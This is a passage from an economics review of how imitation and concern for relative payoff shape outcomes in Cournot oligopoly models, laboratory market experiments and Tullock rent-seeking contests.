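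### Harm without intent

None of these firms wants to hurt another. The firm that moves from 30 to 40 does so by accident, and its rivals copy it because 800 is more than 600. They do not calculate relative payoffs, and they would just as readily copy a firm whose success had not reduced their profits. The harm still matters because it makes the mistake look like a success. If the rivals had still earned 900, they would have had no reason to copy a firm that earned 800.

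Small steps make the damage harder to notice. A firm that raises its output from 30 to 31 loses only 1 in profit and earns more than the others, so they copy it, and then all three earn 837. If one of them moves to 32, it earns 832 against 806, and after the others follow, each earns 768. Each time the firms copy the most profitable one, they all become poorer. Bergin and Bernhardt argue in *Cooperation through Imitation* (2006) that firms can miss such a decline when they cannot recall how their earlier choices performed.

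In *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, Alós-Ferrer (2001) objects to the model's assumption that firms forget what they earned last quarter. Forgetting makes sense in biology, where animals live for one period and their offspring replace them. Firms, however, survive and presumably try to learn, and a firm can hardly recognize an error without comparing the result with an earlier one.

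### One remembered period

In Alós-Ferrer's model, firms remember the previous period as well as the current one, and copy the quantity that earned the most in either. If all three firms produce 30 and one moves to 40, it earns a profit of 800 while the others earn 600. But all three remember earning 900 at 30, so they go back to 30.

Outputs other than the Nash equilibrium can also persist. Suppose all three firms produce 35 and earn 525 each. If one raises its output to 40, it earns 400 and the others earn 350. All three remember earning 525 at 35, so they return to it. If one cuts its output to 30, it earns 600, more than before, but the two firms still at 35 earn 700, so everyone again returns to 35.

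Comparing today's profit with yesterday's favours moves towards the Nash output, while comparing it with rivals' profits favours moves towards the Walrasian output. Between these two outputs, no single mistake can earn a firm more than both its rivals' profits and yesterday's profit. Below the Nash output, both comparisons favour raising output. For example, a firm that moves from 20 to 30 while the others stay at 20 earns 1,500, which is more than its rivals' 1,000 and the 1,200 that every firm remembers from before the move.

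Alós-Ferrer proves that the stochastically stable outputs are exactly those from Nash to Walrasian. The proof assumes that marginal cost rises with output and, for three or more firms, that the steps between quantities are small. The result holds whenever firms remember one period or more.

Within the stable range, the market moves only if two mistakes happen at once. If all firms produce 35 and then one switches to 36 and another to 34, the price stays at 15 and the firm at 36 earns the most, so the others copy it. With three or more firms, output falls less directly. One firm has to stop producing while another expands. The expanding firm then earns the most and the others copy it, which pushes the price below marginal cost. A firm that then cuts its output sharply does better than its rivals and than it did before. Alós-Ferrer suggests, while admitting that the reading is risky, that output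 in such a market would move in rough cycles, creeping up past the Walrasian level and then dropping.

The theorem gives a range of outputs but not how often each occurs. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2017), in *Cournot vs. Walras*, list this as a limitation, along with the specific assumptions about demand and cost. Not every kind of learning from experience undoes the Walrasian result. In Alós-Ferrer, Ania and Vega-Redondo (1997), *From Walrasian Oligopolies to Natural Monopoly*, firms imitate others, learn from their own experience and experiment only with nearby outputs. Price still settles at marginal cost if the number of firms is fixed and greater than one.

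### Judging an output by its average

Bergin and Bernhardt also give firms a memory, but the outcome is very different because their firms judge each quantity by its average profit over all the periods they remember.

At the Walrasian outcome, each firm produces 40 and earns nothing. If one firm cuts its output to 39, the price rises to 1. That firm earns 39 and the others earn 40, so under Vega-Redondo's rule it would return to 40. But firms that remember two periods average the 40 with the previous period's zero. Producing 40 has then earned an average of only 20, so they copy the cut, and two periods of memory are enough to move the market away from the Walrasian outcome.

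A longer memory can sustain collusion if firms judge each quantity by its average remembered profit. Suppose the firms have produced 20 for a long time, earning 1,200 each, and one switches to 30. It earns 1,500 and the others follow, but then each earns only 900. After two periods at 900, the average profit from producing 30 has fallen to 1,100, while the average from producing 20 is still close to 1,200, so the firms go back to 20. If they judged each quantity by its best remembered profit, as Alós-Ferrer's firms do, they would not go back. The 1,500 would remain the highest profit in memory until they forgot it, and by then they would have forgotten the older 1,200 too.

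Bergin and Bernhardt prove that the collusive outcome is the only stochastically stable state if firms remember enough periods. In their example of two firms with three possible outputs, 14 periods are enough, or three if firms count only the latest result from each output. No firm makes an agreement or threatens to punish another, so the firms would reach the collusive outcome without intending to collude.

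Getting there depends on chance, though. When all three firms produce 30, a firm that alone cuts its output to 29 earns 899, less than its earlier 900, so the others do not follow. If two firms make this cut in the same period, they earn 928 each. The third earns 960, but the average profit from producing 30 is still below 928 because it includes many earlier periods at 900, so all three adopt 29. The market can stay where it is, possibly for a long time, until such coincidences occur.

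### A firm with lower overheads

Vega-Redondo also assumes that all firms have the same costs. Apesteguia and colleagues, whose 2008 paper is the source of the three-firm market, show that the result depends heavily on this assumption. They give one firm a fixed advantage, such as lower rent or a bonus that doesn't depend on its output. The other firms see its higher profit but not the reason for it, so they copy its output.

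Suppose the bonus is 50 and all three firms produce 40, so the price is zero. If the favoured firm cuts its output to 39.5, the price rises to 0.50. The firm earns 19.75 from sales and 69.75 in all, while each of the others earns 20. The bonus makes it the most profitable firm, so the others also cut their output to 39.5. Without the bonus, it would have earned slightly less than the others, and they would not have copied the cut.

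The other firms will keep copying the favoured firm's output cuts. Each cut of half a unit costs the favoured firm half the price relative to its rivals, so with a bonus of 50 it stays ahead as long as the price is below 100. The price does not rise above 60 between the Walrasian outcome and the collusive one, so output can drift all the way down to 20 through a series of single mistakes. It can also drift back up, as before. Because one mistake can move the market to the next quantity in either direction, every state in which all firms produce the same amount is stochastically stable.

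Apesteguia and colleagues prove that any difference in fixed costs, however small, has this effect if the steps between quantities are fine enough. The steps must be fine because a large cut in output leaves the favoured firm earning less than the others despite its bonus. If it went straight from 40 to 30, it would earn 350 including its bonus, while the others would earn 400 and stay at 40. With a bonus of 1, the steps would have to be about a sixtieth of a unit for output to drift down to the collusive level.

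Every state is stable, but the states need not be equally common, so Apesteguia and colleagues simulated 10,000 markets for 60 periods each. Excluding the bonus itself, profits were 35 per cent higher with the bonus when firms made mistakes 20 per cent of the time, and 38 per cent higher when they made mistakes 10 per cent of the time. The bonus therefore had a substantial effect on simulated firms even in a short run with frequent mistakes, but Apesteguia and colleagues did not find this effect among people in the laboratory.

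Firms that deliberately maximized relative payoff would keep producing 40 despite the bonus. Imitation therefore leads to the same outcome as relative-payoff maximization when firms are identical, but can lead to a different one when their costs differ.

### Copying only similar firms

A high-cost firm may have good reason not to copy a low-cost one. In *Long run equilibria in an asymmetric oligopoly*, Tanaka (1999) studies a market with both kinds of firm, in which each firm imitates only those with the same costs. In the long run, each group produces its competitive output, where price equals its marginal cost. This result assumes that marginal cost rises with output and that the steps between possible quantities shrink towards zero.

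*Evolutionary stability in asymmetric oligopoly* challenges Tanaka's conclusion. It converts the market into a symmetric game before applying Schaffer's definition, and finds that the stable price can be a weighted average of the firms' different marginal costs. The corresponding state is also stochastically stable under imitation with experiments. Economists who start from the same definition of stability can therefore predict different prices when firms' costs are unequal.

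### Firms in other markets

Firms might also copy firms in other markets. A petrol station could imitate the most profitable station in its own town, or stations in similar towns elsewhere. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler find that whom firms copy affects the outcome more than the exact copying rule does.

Suppose there are three separate markets, every firm produces 30, and one firm switches to 40. It earns 800 and its direct rivals earn 600. If firms look only at their counterparts in the other markets, which still earn 900 at 30, the deviator switches back and its direct rivals have no reason to change. The Nash equilibrium is then the only stochastically stable state, for the same reason that comparison with unharmed firms weakened spite in Ireland's model. In the simulations, output averaged 30.3 over 60 periods when firms watched only their counterparts and 37.7 when they watched only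 their direct rivals.

Firms that watched both groups produced 33.6 on average. Their choices also depend on how they judge a quantity that earned different amounts in different markets. Suppose every firm in all three markets produces 40, and one cuts its output to 30 and earns 300. Each of its direct rivals sees two firms earning 400 from producing 40 (itself and the other rival) and two counterparts in other markets earning nothing from it. A rival that compares average profits copies the cut, because 40 earned only 200 on average. A rival that compares the highest profits stays at 40, because 40 earned as much as 400. In the simulation, where firms could produce 20, 23, 30, 36 or 40, the stable outputs are 30 and 36 if firms use averages. If they use the highest profit, 40 is also stable.

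### Copying in proportion to the gap

Under imitate-the-best, a firm switches completely even if the winner earned only a penny more. Schlag (1998), in *Why Imitate, and If So, How?*, studies people who repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs and can each observe one other person. Schlag finds that the best rule, among those with limited memory that raise expected payoffs whatever the underlying odds, is to copy someone who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did.

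Schlag's approach predicts the Nash equilibrium in Cournot markets, while Vega-Redondo's predicts the Walrasian outcome. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler trace the difference to the assumption about whom firms observe, not to Schlag's gentler copying rule. Firms that watch their direct rivals still reach the Walrasian outcome under any rule where they never copy a quantity that did worse than their own and copy the best one at least some of the time. Copying in proportion to the profit gap would make small steps slower, because rivals would be less likely to follow them. A move from 30 to 31 opens a gap of only 29, compared with 200 for a move from 30 to 40.

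Schlag later proposed two rules for people who can observe two others. One meets both conditions. Under the other, a firm occasionally copies a quantity that did worse than its own, and then every shared output is stochastically stable, whomever the firms watch. To find the stable states, theorists count only mistakes, and they treat a copying step that happens one time in a hundred like one that happens every time. A market could therefore spend much more time at high outputs than at low ones even though every shared output is stochastically stable.

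### Copying a way of thinking

Firms may also imitate how a successful competitor makes decisions, rather than what it produces. In Thijssen (2002), *Evolution of Conjectures in Cournot Oligopoly*, each firm chooses the most profitable output given its belief about how rivals will respond to a change in that output. From time to time it adopts the belief of the most profitable firm. A firm that expects its rivals to cut one unit for each unit it adds will act as if it could not affect the price, which leads to the Walrasian outcome. Thijssen finds that this outcome is approximately the only stochastically stable state if firms revise their beliefs much less often than their outputs. In simulations of 150 periods, the Walrasian outcome was the most common and became more common over time, but the Nash and collusive outputs also appeared often.

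In *Walrasian versus Cournot behavior in an oligopoly of boundedly rational firms*, Radi lets firms choose between two rules. Under the first, a firm assumes its rivals will repeat their last output and picks the most profitable output in response. Under the second, it takes the last price as given and produces until marginal cost reaches that price. More firms adopt whichever rule is more profitable. If marginal cost rises steeply with output, firms come to use the price-taking rule and the market reaches the Walrasian outcome.

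If marginal cost rises slowly, price-takers change their output sharply in response to a small change in price. They produce too much after a high price and too little after a low one, so the market does not settle at the Walrasian outcome even if every firm follows the price-taking rule. The other rule can then replace it and bring the industry to the Nash equilibrium. Radi concludes that an economist who observes Nash outputs cannot rule out that the firms are imitating whoever does best.

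## Do people in market experiments copy, compete or collude?

Laboratory experiments can help tell apart decision rules that lead to the same output, because the experimenter controls what each seller knows. A seller who sees only the rivals' total output cannot copy the most profitable rival, and a seller who knows nothing about demand cannot calculate the most profitable response. In the experiments below, each student ran a firm on a computer, chose an output (or, in one case, a price) every period, and earned cash in proportion to the firm's profit; only one group earned money for finishing ahead of a rival.

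### Seeing what rivals earn

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, put 120 people into markets of four firms for 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. Total output would be 49.5 under collusion, 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 at the Walrasian outcome. The five versions of the experiment differed in what participants knew. The table gives average total output over the last 20 periods.

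| What participants knew about demand and costs | Rivals' individual results hidden | Each rival's output and profit shown |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with a calculator that found the best response | 82.6 | 91.6 |
| Only that conditions were constant and the same for all, and that price fell as output rose | not tested | 96.4 |
| Nothing | 93.6 | 138.9 |

Participants produced more when they could see how each rival had done. In the top row, this information raised output from close to the Nash level to almost two thirds of the way to the Walrasian level. Knowing more about the market lowered output, but no group managed to collude.

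The 96.4 is close to Vega-Redondo's prediction of 99, although it leaves out one market where a participant produced 99 or 100 units almost every period. The 138.9 is too high for copying to explain. At that output the price is zero and every unit loses money, so the smallest producer loses least, and people who copied the best performer would have reduced their output. Huck and colleagues suspected that these participants did not understand the situation. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, in *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, add that people who know nothing tend to start near the middle of the permitted range. Here the middle was 50, twice a firm's Walrasian output, so where people started may explain much of the high output in the bottom row.

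Most participants did not simply copy the most profitable firm, even with all the information on the screen. In the version at the top right of the table, 16 of the 24 participants adjusted their output significantly towards the best response, 11 towards the average of their rivals and six towards the output of the most profitable firm. Huck and colleagues suggest that a few committed copiers may have been enough to make these markets more competitive.

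*Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1998), a follow-up with 96 participants, compared markets where firms choose quantities with markets where they choose prices. The quantity half has the same averages and standard deviations as the top row of the table, so it looks like the same data rather than a second confirmation. In the price half, four firms sold differentiated goods. The Nash price was 39.25, and copying the most profitable firm would in theory bring the price down to 31.8. Over the last 20 periods, the price averaged 45.2 when participants saw only their rivals' average price and 41.3 when they saw each rival's price and profit. Imitation would lower the price in the second case, as happened, but with six markets in each version the difference was not statistically significant,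 and both averages were above the Nash price.

### Outputs without profits

Information about rivals can also help firms collude. In *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans, 2002), groups of three firms competed for 100 periods, and everyone knew demand and costs. After each period, one set of participants learned only total output, another also saw each rival's output, and a third saw each rival's profit as well.

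Bigoni (2008), in *Information and Learning in Oligopoly*, summarizes the results of market experiments. When participants saw only total output, the markets that settled did so at the Nash equilibrium. When they could see individual outputs, some markets settled at the collusive outcome. The Walrasian outcome was common only when participants could also see individual profits, and even then some markets colluded.

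Participants who saw individual outputs could have worked out the profits, since they knew the costs. Displaying the profits therefore probably mattered because it drew attention to who was ahead. Without that display, participants may have paid more attention to the "exemplary" firm, the one whose output would give the highest joint profit if everyone chose it. Offerman and colleagues considered the possibility that people follow this firm, which would lead to collusion.

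Bigoni also describes an experiment by Stephen Rassenti, Stanley Reynolds, Vernon Smith and Ferenc Szidarovszky in which information about rivals had no significant effect. Five firms competed for 75 periods, and some participants saw each rival's output while others saw only the total. But costs differed between firms and were private, so nobody could tell which rival was earning the most. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what people do when they can see who is most successful.

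Competition authorities face the same question when they decide whether firms may publish data about themselves. George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts are the main obstacle to a cartel, which implies that publishing each firm's prices would help cartels survive. Huck and colleagues mention a Danish case that fits this view. The competition council published individual concrete producers' prices and stopped after prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent. The evidence is weak because it comes from one industry with no comparison group. The case does not contradict the experiments, however, because the council published prices and not profits.

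### Do people copy more when they are confused?

If people copy because they cannot work out what is best, they should copy more when the market is harder to understand. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend tested this with markets of two or three firms that lasted 22 periods. In the easy version, students had unlimited time and a table that showed the profits from every combination of outputs. In the hard version, they had one minute per decision and awkwardly arranged lists of prices and costs, and the screen marked the previous period's most profitable output with asterisks. The hardest version was the same but without the list of prices. The last two periods paid ten times as much as the others.

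With two firms, the Nash output was 20 each and the Walrasian output 30. Average output in the last two periods was 18.2 in the easy version, 23.4 in the hard one and 22.4 in the hardest. With three firms, the Nash output was 22 and the Walrasian output 30, and the averages were 23.7, 24.3 and 26.4. Harder markets were somewhat more competitive, but the increase was statistically significant only with two firms.

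More copying does not seem to be the reason. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend estimated how well several rules explained whether participants raised or lowered output. Participants had a strong tendency to move towards the most profitable firm's output in every version, but it was no stronger in the hard ones. They did move less reliably towards their best response in the hard versions. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend conclude that people are reluctant to imitate, but their estimates seem to support only the narrower conclusion that confusion does not make people copy more.

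Where people copied, the market behaved much as Vega-Redondo's theory predicts. In the hardest three-firm version, two markets had average outputs of 28.7 and 29.3, close to the Walrasian level. Of the six participants who copied most, out of 18, four were in those two markets.

The range of permitted outputs probably explains some of the gap between these results and those of Huck and colleagues. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend capped output at 32, just above the Walrasian level, so random choices pulled the average down. Huck and colleagues allowed up to 100 units, about four times the Walrasian level, so random choices pulled the average up. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend simulated imitators under 3,600 combinations of assumptions, and the higher cap always led to higher average output. An average near the Walrasian level is therefore weak evidence of copying unless one knows what average random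 choices would have produced.

Bigoni and Fort (2013), in a later paper also called *Information and Learning in Oligopoly*, recorded what information participants looked at before choosing. Four firms competed for 40 periods, with 30 seconds for each decision. Each piece of information was hidden behind a box on the screen, and participants could open only one box at a time. Their choices depended mainly on the best response to what rivals had recently done, and their own past profits mattered at least as much as copying did. But participants who looked up what individual rivals had done tended to copy the most successful one, which made their markets more competitive.

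Participants chose which boxes to open, so those who looked at their rivals may already have wanted to copy them. Huck and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding who saw what. Their experiment shows that information about rivals raises output, and Bigoni and Fort's experiment suggests that copying is part of the reason.

### Copying or trying to win?

People who copy the most profitable firm and people who want to beat their rivals need much the same information and, in a market of identical firms, end up producing the same output. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something that matters to only one group.

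Bosch-Domènech and Vriend ran the easy two-firm market again with 18 students, but paid only the firm with the higher profit in each period, splitting the prize if there was a tie. All 18 students produced the Walrasian output of 30 in the last two periods. Among the students paid in proportion to their profit, none produced more than 22 in those periods, and the most common choice was the collusive output of 15.

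The prize depended on rank, not the size of the lead, but in this market both aims lead to the same output. The comparison shows that people readily find the winning output when they are paid to win. It is also evidence against people having a strong general wish to win, because students who understood the same market but were paid according to their profit stayed far below that output.

Another way to tell copiers from people who want the largest lead is to give one firm the fixed bonus discussed in the previous section, which should affect only the copiers. Apesteguia and colleagues had 45 students play the three-firm market from the first section for 60 periods. In that market, the Nash output is 30 per firm and the Walrasian output is 40. The firms were identical in seven markets. In the other eight, one firm received a bonus of 50 every period, and the experimenters didn't tell the participants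 about it.

Participants did not know the demand curve either. They chose a number from 1 to 40, which stood for an output between 20 and 40, and then saw what everyone in their market had chosen and earned. The 2008 working paper gives these results:

| | Identical firms | One firm with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average output per firm | 34.1 | 34.7 |
| Profit compared with Nash, excluding the bonus | 39.8% lower | 42.2% lower |
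| Most common output | 40 | 40 |

Simulated imitators had earned over a third more with the bonus than without it. The students earned slightly less with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Apesteguia and colleagues therefore suggest that the students may have been trying to maximize their relative payoffs, but say the question needs more study.

A more careful kind of copying would explain the results equally well. If two participants chose the same number and one earned exactly 50 more, the others could see that the extra 50 had nothing to do with output. Once they ignored it, copying the most successful choice would lead back to 40. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that people copy whoever earns the most without considering why, but not against all imitation. The two versions had only seven and eight markets, so the experiment could also have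 missed a moderate effect.

The averages are also well below 40. In the formula from the first section, each firm produces 120/(4 − λ), so outputs of 34.1 and 34.7 correspond to weights on rivals' profit of about 0.48 and 0.54. We can't take these as the typical student's weights, because the average mixes different kinds of behaviour. The most common choice was 40, and many other choices were much lower. Since 40 was also the highest output allowed, any error by someone aiming for it would lower the average. Students choosing at random would have averaged about 30, so they were clearly not doing that, but we can't tell from the average whether they had a mild wish to win or had a strong wish and made mistakes.

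### Twelve hundred periods

People in these experiments earned less because they imitated, and we would expect them to notice eventually. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, gave participants more periods to do so, running 1,200 periods of only four seconds each in less than two hours. Half of the 72 students played in two-firm markets and half in three-firm markets, with new partners after every 400 periods. They did not know demand or costs, but they saw a graph of what everyone in their market had produced and earned in the last period.

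Buyers in this market spend 120 in total whatever the price, and each unit costs 10 to produce. Selling more raises the firms' costs but not their combined revenue, so their joint profit is highest when each produces the minimum of 0.1. With two firms, the Nash output is 3 each and the Walrasian output is 6 each.

In the first 50 periods, median output in the two-firm markets was 4.54, about halfway between the Nash and Walrasian levels. If the experiment had ended there, it would have looked like another competitive market. Output then fell past the Nash level without settling there, and its median over the last 400 periods was 0.28. Median profit rose from about 24 per period to 69, compared with 40 at the Nash equilibrium. Mean output over the same 400 periods was still 1.34, so not every pair cut output that far.

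Friedman and colleagues estimated how participants adjusted their output from one period to the next. In the first 50 periods, participants moved 59 per cent of the way towards the highest output in the market, which is the most profitable as long as price is above cost. They showed no separate tendency to move towards the rival's output when it was lower. In the last 50 periods, the movement towards the highest output fell to 10 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Participants now moved 32 per cent of the way towards the rival's output, whether it was higher or lower than their own.

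This small change makes collusion possible. Suppose both firms produce 3 and earn 40 each. If one cuts its output to 2 and the other matches it, the price rises from 20 to 30 and each earns 50. A firm that then raises its output gains only until its rival matches the increase. Participants also tended to keep changing their output in the same direction after their profit rose, and to reverse direction after it fell. When two firms move together, this habit leads them to lower output, because each joint cut raises both firms' profits.

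They also colluded for longer and returned to collusion sooner after a breakdown. In two-firm markets, the average spell of collusion lasted 24 periods during the first 400 periods and 174 periods during the last 400. After someone broke away, markets took an average of 68 periods to return to collusion at first, but only 14 by the end.

Although the participants otherwise understood the market poorly, they knew that cheating would earn them more in the short run, and many did cheat in the last few periods. At the end of some sessions, Friedman and colleagues asked which of two outputs would earn a firm more, and paid 50 cents for each correct answer. One question was whether a firm should produce 3 or 6 if its rival produces 3. All 12 people who answered it chose 6.

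That choice would lower the firm's own profit from 40 to 30 and its rival's from 40 to 20. It is spiteful in the sense used here, yet these people thought it would raise their own profit. All 12 participants who answered the equivalent question for three firms made the same mistake. They had spent little time near the Nash output and may not have had much chance to learn what happens there. Even so, their answers offer a simpler explanation for high output in experiments where people do not know the demand curve, which is that some participants may have given up profit without realizing it, rather than sacrificing it to get ahead.

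### Two, three or four firms

Collusion was much harder with three firms. Nash output was 2.67 per firm and Walrasian output was 4. Median output fell from 3.46 in the first 50 periods to 2.08 in the last 400, which was below the Nash level but far above the collusive level of 0.1. Only one group colluded perfectly in the last 400 periods. Participants again changed from copying the highest output to matching the others, but their collusive spells averaged 67 periods at the end, compared with 174 for two firms. After collusion broke down, they took 90 periods on average to restore it.

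With two firms, each player knows who broke the arrangement and can punish that rival by raising output. With three, raising output lowers the price for everyone, including the firm that was cooperating. That firm may then raise its output too, and all three would have to cut output together to restore the arrangement.

Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment also titled *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with two and four firms. They kept the 1,200 four-second periods but used the straight-line demand of most earlier experiments, so that the collusive output was no longer at the edge of the permitted range. Groups also stayed together throughout, which should have made collusion easier. The table compares output per firm in the two experiments, with medians for Friedman and colleagues and means for Oechssler and colleagues.

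| Experiment | Firms | Collusive output | Nash output | Walrasian output | First 50 periods | Last 400 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 4.54 | 0.28 |
| Oechssler and colleagues | 2 | 24.75 | 33 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 29.3 |
| Friedman and colleagues | 3 | 0.1 | 2.67 | 4 | 3.46 | 2.08 |
| Oechssler and colleagues | 4 | 12.4 | 19.8 | 24.75 | 29.1 | 22.2 |

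Two-firm markets again became less competitive over time, and their output ended below the Nash level. Four-firm markets also became less competitive, but this stopped after about 600 periods, with output still above the Nash level. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists the result as mixed.

The average of 29.3 describes hardly any of the six two-firm markets, because three sustained collusion and the other three settled near the Nash output. Of the six four-firm markets, three stayed near the Walrasian output for the whole experiment. The other three reached the Nash level at times, and one of these came close to collusion around period 800 before returning to Nash. Oechssler and colleagues find it striking that markets clustered around these benchmarks even though no participant knew the demand curve. With six markets of each size, the exact proportions could easily have been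 different.

The four-firm market has the same demand and costs as the one Huck and colleagues used, so their totals are comparable. In the earlier experiment, four firms with similar information produced 96.4 in total after 40 periods. Four firms here produced 89 in the last 400 of 1,200 periods, still well above the Nash total of 79.2. Participants who had a full description of the market but could not see one another's profits had come closer to Nash in only 40 periods, with a total of 82.6. Long experience often led two firms to collude, but it reduced the output of four firms less than describing the market and hiding rivals' profits did.

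## In which games does competing for relative payoff cause loss, and who bears it?

When sellers in a Cournot market produce more than the Nash output, they earn less but buyers pay less. Competition for relative payoff can also occur in games with no buyers to benefit.

Suppose three crews fish the same lake and sell in a distant market where their catch doesn't affect the price. A day's fishing costs a crew 10 and brings in fish worth 130 minus the total number of days all the crews fish, because each boat catches less when the lake is crowded. Each day's profit is then 120 minus the total number of days, as in the three-firm market but with days in place of units. At the Nash equilibrium each crew fishes for 30 days and earns 900, while crews that maximize relative payoff fish for 40 days each and earn nothing.

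The total catch falls from 4,200 at the collusive level of 20 days each to 3,600 at 30 days and 1,200 at 40. At 40 days, the crews work twice as long as they would if they cooperated and catch less than a third as much fish. If they sold locally, their customers would lose too.

### Acting as if one were too small to matter

The fishery and the Cournot market are both aggregative games, in which each player's payoff depends only on its own action and one summary of everyone's actions, such as total output or total days. A player is "aggregate-taking" if it chooses the best action given the current total and ignores its own effect on it. In a Cournot market, this means taking the price as given. An aggregate-taking crew keeps adding days as long as a day brings in more than it costs, so the crews stop only at a combined 120 days.

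Possajennikov first proved in 2003 that aggregate-taking behaviour is linked to relative payoff, and explains why in *Conjectural Variations in Aggregative Games* (2012). If all players start with the same action, a small change in the total affects each of them equally, so it cancels out of relative payoff, as the change in price did in the Cournot market. This leaves only the direct effect of the player's own action, which is the effect an aggregate-taking player considers. Aggregate-taking players and players who maximize relative payoff therefore satisfy the same first-order condition, although an action can satisfy that condition without being the best one.

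For games where the incentive to raise one's action falls as the total rises, Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2005) prove the stronger result that any aggregate-taking strategy is a finite-population ESS. Suppose everyone uses the aggregate-taking action and one player switches to a larger one. The larger action was no better than the original at the old total, and it is less attractive at the new, higher total. The other players face the same new total and still use the original action, so the deviator cannot get ahead of them. If the player instead switches to a smaller action, the total falls, which makes the original action more attractive than before, so the deviator again does not get ahead.

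As in the Cournot market, this holds however many players switch to the same new action. So if the aggregate-taking action is strictly the best one at its own total, it is also the only stochastically stable outcome under imitate-the-best. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extends Vega-Redondo's imitation result to the same kind of game, with examples that include shared resources and contests for a prize. *Robustness of perfectly competitive equilibria to memory in imitative learning* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2009) shows that the aggregate-taking outcome is still one of the stable outcomes if players remember earlier payoffs.

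When the incentive to raise one's action rises with the total, every ESS is still aggregate-taking, but an aggregate-taking strategy may not be an ESS. Peter Diamond's model of people searching for trading partners is an example. Suppose each person's payoff is their own effort times total effort, minus half the square of their own effort. If nobody searches, total effort is zero, and someone who takes it as given has no reason to search. But a person who chooses an effort of 1 raises the total to 1 and earns 0.5, while the others earn nothing. Zero effort is therefore aggregate-taking but not an ESS.

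### Spending to win a prize

In 1980, Gordon Tullock proposed a model of contests such as lobbying for a monopoly. Each of n players spends money to improve its chance of winning a prize worth V, and nobody gets their money back. In the simplest version, which has constant returns, a player's chance of winning is its share of total spending.

If total spending is X, each unit a player spends buys an expected V/X of the prize. An aggregate-taking player wants to spend more when X is below V and less when it is above. Such players therefore spend V in total, or V/n each, which equals the full value of the prize.

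A player that maximizes its own payoff also takes into account that spending more raises total spending, X, which makes the money it has already spent less effective. If it spends x, one more unit adds V(X − x)/X² to its expected winnings, so it stops when this equals 1. When all n players spend the same amount, X = nx, and each spends V(n − 1)/n² in the Nash equilibrium.

With a prize of 900 and three players, each spends 200 at the Nash equilibrium and has an expected payoff of 100. If one player spends 300 instead, its chance of winning rises to three in seven, but its expected payoff falls to about 86. The expected payoff of each of the other two falls further, to about 57, so the deviator loses 14 but ends up ahead of them. If all three spend 300, each has an expected payoff of zero.

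*Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) shows that relative maximizers can even spend more together than the prize is worth if the contest has increasing returns. In these contests, a player's chance of winning is proportional to its spending raised to a power r above 1, so a player who spends twice as much as a rival is more than twice as likely to win. Each of the n players competing for a prize V spends rV(n − 1)/n² at the Nash equilibrium and rV/n at the ESS. Total spending at the ESS is therefore rV, however many players there are. The table shows the results for three players and a prize of 900.

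| Returns (r) | Nash spending each | Expected payoff at Nash | ESS spending each | Total ESS spending | Expected payoff at the ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 150 | 450 | 150 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 900 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 240 | 60 | 360 | 1,080 | −60 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 0 | 450 | 1,350 | −150 |

### Why not stay out?

When r is 1.2, each player could avoid an expected loss of 60 by spending nothing. But if one player does this while the other two still spend 360 each, those two each have an even chance of winning 900 and an expected profit of 90. The player who spends nothing is then 60 better off than before, but 90 behind each of the others.

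This also explains why the table stops at r = 1.5. At that point each player spends 450, so if one drops out, the other two just break even and nobody is ahead. With a higher r, the remaining two would still lose money, and the dropout would end up ahead of them. For n players, the limit is r = n/(n − 1).

Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objects that imitation is unlikely to lead to this outcome because it can violate individual rationality. People would have to keep copying the best performer even when this caused a loss that they could avoid by doing nothing. Ireland gives a similar reason for allowing deviators to spread only if they break even. Sano's objection does not apply to players who care only about finishing ahead, or whose survival depends on it. Overspending therefore seems more likely where people cannot leave the contest, or where they are judged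 only against the others in it.

Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, questions whether "overspending" is the right word. Suppose the two losers in a three-player contest each pay 450 to fund the winner's prize of 900. Winning is then worth 1,350 more than losing, and with constant returns an ordinary payoff maximizer would spend 300, the same as a relative maximizer spends when the prize comes from outside. In general, ESS spending in an n-player contest for V equals Nash spending in a contest for nV/(n − 1), and total spending never exceeds this larger sum. Leininger argues that contests in nature always have this form, because what one animal wins is no longer there for the others.

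The argument fits a tariff that enriches one industry at the expense of others, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the spending. If the prize is a 900 grant from outside the group and r is 1.2, the three players still pay a total of 1,080 for it.

An all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their bid, is a more extreme contest. With two bidders and a prize of 900, Leininger's method gives ESS bids spread evenly between 0 and 1,800. Together, the bidders spend 1,800 on average, twice the value of the prize. At the Nash equilibrium, bids range from 0 to 900 and the bidders together spend 900 on average.

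If there is an entry fee, players can overspend even without increasing returns. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) lets players choose both their probability of entering and how much to spend. If the contest with constant returns has an entry fee of 120, all three players enter at the ESS and each spend 300, for a total of 1,260 including fees. A player who stayed out would be 120 better off but fall 30 behind the other two. At the Nash equilibrium, players sometimes stay out, and total costs do not exceed the prize on average. With r = 0.75, players overspend at the ESS for any entry fee between about 75 and 546.

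People in contest experiments often spend more than the Nash amount, as we would expect if they cared about relative payoff. But Gu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Roman Sheremeta compared several explanations and found that impulsiveness mattered most.

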